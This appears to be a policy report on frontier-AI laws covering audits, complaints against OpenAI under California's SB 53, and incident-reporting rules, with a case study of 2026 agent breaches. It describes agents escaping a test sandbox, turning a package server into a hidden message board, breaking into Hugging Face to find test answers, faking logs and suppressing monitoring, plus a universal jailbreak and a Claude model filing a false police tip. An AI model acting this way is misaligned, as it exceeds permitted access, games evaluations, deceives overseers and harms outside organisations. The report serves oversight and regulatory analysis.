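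An auditor needs much more than the published text to check a claim that a model is safe to release. The auditor would also want the unredacted framework, the raw test results, records of internal use and the advice that managers received before they decided. Auditors need access to the model too, because testing can reveal weaknesses that a developer's description of its safeguards does not. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK AI Security Institute received a version with OpenAI's safeguards switched on. In about ten hours, its testers found a universal jailbreak, a single message that gets past the safeguards for many different requests. With up to 200 tries per request, it worked on 77.8% of the forbidden requests OpenAI supplied.

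### Self-assessment, annual audits and continuing assessment

SB 53 relies on self-assessment. This is quick and uses the people who know the model best, but the company that profits from a release also decides whether the model is safe enough. The California report described outside risk assessments as essential, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). SB 53, however, only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors.

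In an annual audit, an outside firm compares what the company promised with what it did. Illinois and the middle tier of the FRONTIER Act take this approach. The auditor can see confidential material, but often too late to affect a release. OpenAI released major models in February, June, July and September 2026, so an auditor who came every January would review all four after the public had used them for months.

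Continuing assessment addresses the delay because assessors embedded in the company can question a decision before a release. They can also follow a model that staff use internally but the company never sells. The FRONTIER Act would require continuing assessment by licensed assessors in its top tier. Assessors who work alongside a company all year, and depend on it for access and perhaps fees, may become reluctant to criticise it. A licence that the government can revoke gives them a reason to stay independent, as would a right to publish findings without the company's consent.

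Both kinds of outside check need standards and qualified people, which are scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a policy blueprint from OpenAI, argues that audits would rely on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist and would take years to build. California is trying to start with the assessors. An expert who spoke to CIO Dive about the state's auditing legislation of September 2026 called it a first step towards a system with more required audits. The White House's voluntary commitments move faster, but they put the hiring of auditors before the control standards, so the first auditors may start work without agreed standards.

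### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's first complaint against OpenAI, in February 2026, concerned a promise in the company's older safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework ranks dangerous abilities as High or Critical. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, it requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

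GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI released the model without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI had also not produced a Safeguards Report, which should show that the safeguards were adequate. It acknowledged in the system card that it monitored internal use after the fact and that this monitoring would not have been good enough for such a report.

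OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the policy's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long operation such as a cyberattack without human direction. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

The text of the policy supports the Midas Project's interpretation. OpenAI's condition about autonomy appears in the table column that explains the risk, not in the column that lists the required safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, had interpreted the requirement as the Midas Project later did, though with the word "probably". A second table gives OpenAI some support, because it lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response to long-range autonomy.

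Even on OpenAI's interpretation, the evidence was thin. The company wrote that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. The system card also reports that the US government's CAISI saw the model keep making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. CAISI's experts were using the model, so this does not prove that it could run an attack alone, but it makes the lack of a robust autonomy test more important. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

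The claim of ambiguity may also help OpenAI less than it seems. SB 53's ban on misleading claims exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but the law has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework required. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation.

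### The complaint over the Astra models

By the time of the second complaint, in September 2026, OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to assess new models for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's finding that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for three releases since then: the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

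OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. It said the newer framework explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. But OpenAI identifies the newer document as its framework under SB 53, so following a different policy is not enough to show that it complied.

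The complaint is stronger for some risks than for others. The missing tier for cyberattacks hardly matters, because OpenAI defines Critical in one policy and Tier 3 in the other in almost the same words. The complaint is also weak on manipulation, since OpenAI never defined any tiers for it and SB 53 does not count it as a catastrophic risk. The omission of loss of control is serious, because SB 53 covers it and the Preparedness Framework has no assessment that could replace the missing one.

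The Midas Project still has to address OpenAI's careful wording. The company described most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory" and did not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. The better argument rests on the statute, which requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. OpenAI's report should therefore summarise any assessment of loss of control, and if OpenAI made no such assessment, it may have broken the framework itself.

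The closest thing to an official response came on 16 November 2026, when California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The suit arose from the escapes of OpenAI's agents, not from the missing tiers. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. Its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is right, even a state prosecutor has had trouble getting the records an auditor would need.

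### Weaker promises and minimum standards

Both complaints seek to punish a company for breaking promises it chose to make. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that SB 53 leaves the rules "totally up to" the companies, which then have to follow them. One objection is that companies facing penalties for broken promises will make fewer promises.

Anthropic's conduct supports this. It already had a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to specific abilities, but shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, the new document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The law therefore did not cover the stronger promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

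Competition would probably have weakened companies' voluntary safety promises even without SB 53. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the promise in its voluntary policy to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that policy, said the old version had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, pointed to competitors "blazing ahead". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar promises.

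Gallagher proposes minimum standards that companies cannot write for themselves. She compares them to accounting rules, which in the United States come from an independent expert board under a federal regulator. Auditing alone would not be enough, because a company can easily pass an audit against a framework with weak requirements. Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, has argued instead that SB 53 is right not to prescribe standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to know the best ones. An expert board could revise its rules faster than a legislature, but it would need staff who understand frontier models, and the companies employ many of those people.

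The EU Code's minimum standard led OpenAI to promise more than it had on its own, but not in much detail. The Code requires every signatory to address the risks of manipulation and loss of control. Neither is a main category in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote for itself, but both appear in the framework it wrote for regulators. In that second framework, the section on manipulation has no tiers, and most of the section on loss of control is provisional.

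Minimum standards can also favour the companies that already meet them. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require stronger security and monitoring of models during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as warning that the costs would fall on smaller developers and could form a "moat" around OpenAI. He also accepted that the protections may be necessary. Limiting the requirements to large developers, as SB 53 does with its framework requirement, would spare most small firms.

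A legislature could start with standards for evidence, which go out of date more slowly than technical safeguards. It could require each framework to set at least one measurable threshold for every listed risk, and each model report to give the result for each threshold. It could also require a company that weakens a promise to publish the change before its next release, instead of up to 30 days after making it. Companies would still choose many of their own safeguards, but outsiders could see which ones they had chosen and whether they had followed them.

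## Reporting an incident

A provider writes its safety framework and model reports before it knows how a model will behave in use, and files an incident report to tell the authorities if something later goes wrong. The laws differ most in how serious an event must be before it has to be reported. California and New York mainly require reports of events that injure or kill people. The FRONTIER Act would also require reports of stolen weights and loss of control over a model, even when nobody is hurt.

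### From detection to correction

Suppose at 9:00 on a Monday a chemical company tells a provider that an agent running on the provider's model ignored an order to stop and opened a valve, injuring two workers. The provider first has to find out what happened. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, starts with detection and triage, followed by investigation and response, and then external reporting. Here a customer reported the incident, but monitoring software, an employee or a stranger could also do so. California's Cal OES portal accepts incident reports from the public as well as from developers.

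The provider then compares the facts with each law's definition of an incident. By noon on Tuesday its logs show that the agent received the order and carried on. On Friday evening its lawyers conclude that this was a loss of control that caused bodily injury.

These times matter because each law's reporting period starts at a different moment. The RAISE Act's reporting clause, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), gives a provider 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The logs probably support that belief on Tuesday, so the report is due at noon on Friday, before the lawyers have finished. California's SB 53, as reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack, starts the period when the provider "discovers" the incident and does not specify whether a strong suspicion counts. The EU Code starts it when the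 provider becomes aware that its model was involved, which in this example is probably Monday.

The first report can be short. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use. The provider does not need to know the cause yet. Its engineers then preserve the logs, try to reproduce the agent's behaviour and check whether the same fault has affected other customers.

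Under the two state laws, a provider that learns more after filing its report "may" amend it, but neither law requires a final report. New York could add that requirement by regulation, because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the responsible office consider requiring further information after an incident. The EU Code requires an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolution.

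The provider also needs to correct the fault, but the state reporting clauses do not require this. SB 53 only requires a large developer to follow whatever incident response its own framework describes. The EU AI Act goes slightly further by requiring a provider to report possible corrective measures along with the incident. In the example, the provider might retrain the agent to obey stop commands, give the plant a separate switch that cuts the agent off, and test both before the agent controls a valve again.

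### What counts as an incident

The definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are almost identical, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same four categories with fewer conditions. Another federal bill, the U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), covers much more. Its author, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, described it as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS. The Commerce Department would decide which models it applies to.

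| Event | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Yes, without harm | Yes, including attempts with a credible chance of success | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Yes, without harm | Yes, including attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown | Only if it leads to a listed harm or breach |
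| Model deceives its developer | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same condition | Yes | Only if it leads to a listed harm or breach |
| Other harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Same | No separate category | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law |
| Dangerous ability, with no event | No | No | Yes, for cyberattacks, weapons and automated AI research | No |

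An earlier version of SB 53 was closer to the FRONTIER Act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, lists limiting some incident categories to actual harm among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. As a result, a thief could copy the weights of California's most dangerous model and the provider would not have to report the theft to the state until somebody was hurt. By then the authorities would have lost time they could have used to warn likely targets.

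There is a similar gap for property damage. If an agent escaped its operator's control and destroyed $200 million of business records without injuring anyone, the damage would fall below the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk. California and New York would probably receive no report. The EU Code has no such threshold, and its only test is whether the damage is serious.

Two phrases in the American texts need more precise wording. The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", which could mean that nobody was able to stop the model, or only that the model did something its controls should have prevented. A drafter could instead list observable events, such as a model continuing after a stop command or entering a system that the provider had closed to it. The texts also leave unclear whether harm from a catastrophic risk must be as large as the definition of that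 risk requires. If an attack that could have killed hundreds kills three people, a provider might argue that the catastrophic risk never materialised.

Developers deliberately test whether models will deceive them, and a duty to report every positive result would make such tests less attractive. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act therefore exclude deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. The exclusion does not cover a model that hides a mistake during a test of its programming skills, because that test was not designed to elicit deception. It also does not cover loss of control. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a provider that lost control of a model during a test would have to report it like any other loss of control.

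Moran's bill also excludes some evaluation results, but only if the test was designed to produce the behaviour and was its sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do after release. The last condition prevents a provider from dismissing a realistic warning as a test result. It also depends on the provider's prediction about its own model.

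The EU Code leaves out misconduct that causes neither a security breach nor measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the example of AI agents that filled a dormant wiki with posts, an incident that does not fit cleanly into any of the Code's categories. Such behaviour may be the earliest sign that a provider's controls are failing.

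### The deadlines

| Rule | Event | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Cal OES |
| SB 53 | Incident posing imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours from discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
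| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Incident posing imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours from discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (pending) | Any activity the bill lists | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; sooner for imminent or ongoing risk | Secretary of Commerce |
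| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days from awareness | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | 5 days from awareness | Same |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days from awareness | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days from awareness | Same |

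The 24-hour rule applies to danger that remains. If the agent at the chemical plant has already been switched off and no other customer uses it, California's 15-day deadline applies even though people were injured. If the same agent runs ten other plants, the provider has 24 hours. Notifying Cal OES as well as the police would be wise in that case, because the statute is unclear on whether the urgent report replaces the ordinary one.

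The EU allows ten days to report a death but only two to report a disrupted power grid. A failing grid needs a quick public response, while working out how a model contributed to a death can take longer. Moran's bill would send the most urgent warnings to leaders of Congress within 48 hours of receipt and other reports within 30 days.

A short deadline produces incomplete and sometimes mistaken reports. However, most large providers already have staff who work to the 72-hour deadline, because European data-protection law gives companies the same time to report a breach of personal data. California's 15 days allow a better first report, but an agent that runs all day can do a great deal in that time.

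### How low to set the trigger

The best-known argument for reporting events that cause no harm comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

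Moran's bill is the only one of these texts that makes near misses reportable in their own right. It covers serious incidents that were reasonably likely to happen and didn't happen only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. If a model tried to send its weights to an outside server and failed because the server was full, the developer would have to report it. If the developer's own firewall stopped the attempt, the near-miss clause would not apply, though the attempt might fall under another category. The clause therefore leaves out incidents that a safeguard stopped, even when four other safeguards failed first.

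A low trigger can produce more reports than officials can review. Suppose a provider's agents carry out 5 million tasks a day and try to get around a safeguard in one of every 100,000. Under a literal reading of Moran's bill, that one company would have to file 50 reports a day, or 350 within each seven-day deadline. Officials could easily overlook an important one. Ziosi and colleagues say California must decide early how to triage incident information, and a lower trigger makes triage more important.

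A high trigger has the opposite problem, because an authority may receive no reports for years and learn nothing about how incidents develop. Grading reports by severity would address both problems. A provider could report a theft of weights or a real loss of control within days, and send counts and typical examples of minor events every three months. The EU Code does this to a modest extent by requiring reports on serious incidents to include related patterns, such as data on near misses.

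### Penalties and the incentive to look

All these reporting deadlines start to run when a provider has some form of knowledge of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring may have fewer duties than one with good monitoring. If each report also makes a lawsuit or a stricter rule more likely, the company has a reason to monitor less. New York's reasonable-belief test stops a company from delaying a formal decision once it has the facts, but does not require the company to collect them.

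The penalties for failing to report are small for the largest companies. California's legislature reduced its maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states apply these penalties only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report. Under Moran's bill, the maximum would be $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, so a report 30 days late could cost $60 million.

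Detection is also a problem for the state. ARI, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Heavier fines are therefore less useful than they seem, since a company weighs the fine against its chance of being caught. Minimum standards for monitoring would help more, because an auditor could check compliance before anything went wrong.

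Moran's bill offers companies protection in exchange for prompt reports. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no government could use its contents to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action. Authorities could still act on the report to prevent harm, and the company would remain liable if a plaintiff proved the facts from other sources. The limit on evidence makes it safer for companies to report candidly. The ban on using reports to regulate is harder to justify, because a department that learned of a recurring fault from them might be unable to use them to order the company to fix it.

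Aviation offers a narrower form of protection. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, opened a confidential channel for reporting mistakes. Many people in the industry did not trust it, so the space agency NASA took it over the following year as a neutral party. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing their lessons. If the FAA later discovers an accidental violation by other means, it waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots and other aviation workers now file roughly 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that people are more willing to report when the body receiving the reports is not the one that enforces the rules.

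An AI version of aviation's confidential incident reporting system would cover far fewer companies, which would make reports harder to anonymize. Removing a name protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a description of an unreleased model with unusual abilities could immediately identify its developer. Engineers might still benefit from such a system, especially if they could report a fault without first persuading their employer that it met the legal definition of an incident.

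### Confidential reports and OpenAI's public deadlines

California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and under the EU Code providers send them only to authorities. Secrecy is useful because a report may describe a security flaw that the provider has not yet fixed, but it also prevents customers from judging their own risk and other providers from looking for the same flaw.

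Each state will publish anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. A flaw that several providers share could therefore remain unknown to most of them for a year. California officials can share individual reports with the federal government and other agencies sooner, after considering trade secrets and security, but the law does not require them to warn other developers.

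OpenAI has chosen to publish some incidents itself. It announced its procedure on 16 September 2026, after the July breach that it describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. A larger investigation, typically of a complex case involving another organisation, takes longer. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against disclosure.

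This trigger is much lower than those in the state laws, and an event can qualify without hurting anyone. The first six cases included models that uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, and models that used an internal software store to exchange answers between training runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

The deadlines are not entirely firm, because OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on and can delay details for security or legal reasons. The most serious cases may therefore take the longest to reach the public. The first cases also show that it matters when a deadline starts. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as behaviour the company observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, eleven months before publication. If both are right, OpenAI took months to notice that event, and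 no deadline that starts at discovery would have made it public sooner.

Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide framework had explicit disclosure standards. The Next Web qualifies a similar statement by noting that OpenAI had signed the EU Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that expanding the current laws would be more durable. It would also help if OpenAI took the smaller step of putting its deadlines into the framework that SB 53 requires, because California could then penalise the company for missing them.

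### Protection for employees

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has failed to report something. SB 53 protects employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

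These protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but a data-centre technician who notices an unexplained transfer of weights may not. The legislature removed contractors from the bill. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report suspected violations of law, but it helps less when an event is dangerous but legal, or when the definition of an incident is too narrow to require a report.

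MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. An employee in New York would have to rely on the state's general labour law. At the federal level, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft Great American AI Act included employee protections alongside incident reporting. Moran's bill protects a company that files a report but has no provision for an employee who files one against the company's wishes.

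Company policies can cover more people than statutes. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to all personnel, lets them report anonymously and forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. A statute gives stronger protection because the employer cannot rewrite it during a dispute.

### One report for several authorities

A serious incident can trigger several reporting deadlines at once. If thieves stole a model's weights and used them in an attack that injured people, the provider would have five days to tell the AI Office and 15 days to tell California. From January it would also have 72 hours to tell New York. Each extra report takes time from the people trying to contain the damage.

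California and New York can both let a federal report replace the state one. Each can designate a federal rule whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A provider that declares it will follow the federal rule then meets its state reporting duty by complying with that rule. If it breaks the federal rule, it also violates state law. New York also requires the provider to send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so its officials might have to ask the federal government about an incident in their own state.

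Congress has not yet passed a reporting law that the states could designate. Until it does, a provider can keep one factual record of an incident, written to meet the shortest deadline, and adapt it for each authority. A shared international format would save further work.

### The power to investigate

A report contains only what the provider has found and chosen to include. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review incident reports, but its reporting clause does not let the office demand logs, question engineers or test the model. The European Commission can request documents and conduct its own evaluation of a general-purpose model.

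Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony and investigate abroad, but only to enforce the reporting duty. The department could find out whether a company hid an incident, but it would rely largely on the company to explain the technical cause.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of American aviation accidents. It is independent of the FAA, can compel evidence, and publishes its findings and recommendations. It cannot fine an airline or change a safety rule, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. This gives witnesses less reason to treat the investigators as opponents. The FAA can still punish violations it proves with other evidence.

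The United States tried to copy this model for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the next year with members from government and industry. Its best-known report, in April 2024, examined how Chinese hackers had entered the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft had cooperated with the review, which depended on its help because the board could not issue subpoenas.

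In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. An executive order had created the board, so the new administration could end its work without a vote in Congress. Although the Microsoft report shows that a review board can reach an unwelcome conclusion about a powerful company, the dismissals show why an investigator of AI incidents would need a statute, its own budget and members whom the government cannot remove during an inquiry.

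It would also need to act quickly, because a provider can update a model, delete its logs and rebuild the test environment within days, whereas aircraft wreckage stays much as it fell. A law could require the provider to preserve the model version, the agent's full record of actions and the relevant security settings from the moment it suspects an incident.

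## Applying the reporting rules to the 2026 agent breaches

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Anthropic disclosed similar breaches within days. These cases are a hard test for the reporting rules because the intrusions were serious but injured nobody, and happened while the companies were still testing the models internally.

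### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can break into software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked on isolated machines without internet access. They could reach one internal server to install software packages, and they used it to escape the isolated environment.

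According to OpenAI's August technical report, the problem began during training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Others added their own notes, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

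On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using the server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After the server failed on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and blocked the flaws they knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

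OpenAI states that the leaders handling the July incident were unaware of the message board, which is hard to reconcile with responders having identified it on 27 June. The information may never have reached the leaders, but a regulator would probably treat what the responders knew as the company's knowledge. That matters for any reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident.

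### The break-in and its disclosure

The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI later found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the attack. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials that were already exposed online.

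Over the next three days, agents combined stolen credentials with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, which cites an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

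Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know which model was behind it. On 19 July, OpenAI's security team received an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. OpenAI connected this activity to the intrusion on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

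For four days after announcing the attack, Hugging Face did not know the source. If OpenAI had reported the compromise of its package server in early July, an authority could have compared that report with Hugging Face's. This is a practical reason for reporting an escape before anyone is harmed, provided the authority has staff who would see the connection.

The California Attorney General says in the state's complaint that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's published accounts attribute the discovery to its own alert. The independent investigation by METR and Redwood cannot settle this disagreement, because they agreed to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July and not to assess how well OpenAI responded.

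### Anthropic's breaches and the false police tip

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. On 9 October, Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

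In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, Fortune, October 2026). A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the time it took to detect the tip.

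Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed against five AI companies in November, cites press reports of other cases, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and a model that got past a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia. None of these cases involved an injury, so California's law would probably not have required a report.

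### How each rule applies to the Hugging Face breach

The table applies each rule to two possible starting dates. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of its package server, and on 20 July it connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Apart from the finding by California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the answers are interpretations that no court or regulator has confirmed. The dates for SB 53 and the RAISE Act show when a report would have been due if the event had qualified.

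| Rule | Reportable? | Main reason | Due if the period began on 5 July | Due if it began on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, according to Cal OES | Nobody died or suffered bodily injury | 20 July | 4 August |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Probably not | Almost the same definition as SB 53 | 8 July | 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Probably | Loss of control counts without harm | 8 July | 23 July |
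| AI Incident Reporting Act (pending) | Probably | Evading oversight counts without harm | 12 July | 27 July |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, if the AI Act covers the testing | A serious cybersecurity breach | 10 July | 25 July |

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act also require that the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI describes the research model behind most of the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its main models, but does not give a compute figure in its accounts of the incident. The table assumes the model is above the threshold.

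### The words that exclude the breach in California

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident clearly support the office's conclusion.

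What happened at OpenAI does not fall under the rules' loss-of-control category, though "loss of control" is the natural description of it. That category, like the one for stolen weights, requires "death or bodily injury", however many servers the agents entered. The category for catastrophic risks that materialise does not fit either, since nothing published about the damage suggests a cost near $1 billion.

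The remaining category, a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, is harder to rule out. Mission Local reports that the agents left secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED concluded that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But ExploitGym tests whether a model can break into software, not whether it will deceive the company running the test. The exclusion would also be harder to apply to the earlier message board, which began during training.

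A report under this category would still require the deception to show "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase that SB 53 does not explain. OpenAI could argue that agents cheating on a test are very different from an attack that kills 50 people. The state could reply that OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and said it showed that its agents could take dangerous actions without human direction. Cal OES's finding is therefore reasonable but less obvious than the lack of injuries suggests.

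In early October, OpenAI reported another problem that fits the category better. Agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, and the only remaining question would be how much the behaviour increased catastrophic risk. Cal OES could help every provider by publishing guidance on how it interprets the catastrophic-risk requirement.

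### New York and the federal bills

New York's RAISE Act would probably have produced no report either, because it has the same injury conditions. If the deception category did apply, New York's reasonable-belief test could have started the reporting period as early as 27 June, when responders identified the message board.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report because it covers loss of control even if nobody is injured and even during a test. If the 72-hour reporting period had started on 27 June, the report would have been due on 30 June. If it had started on 5 July, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

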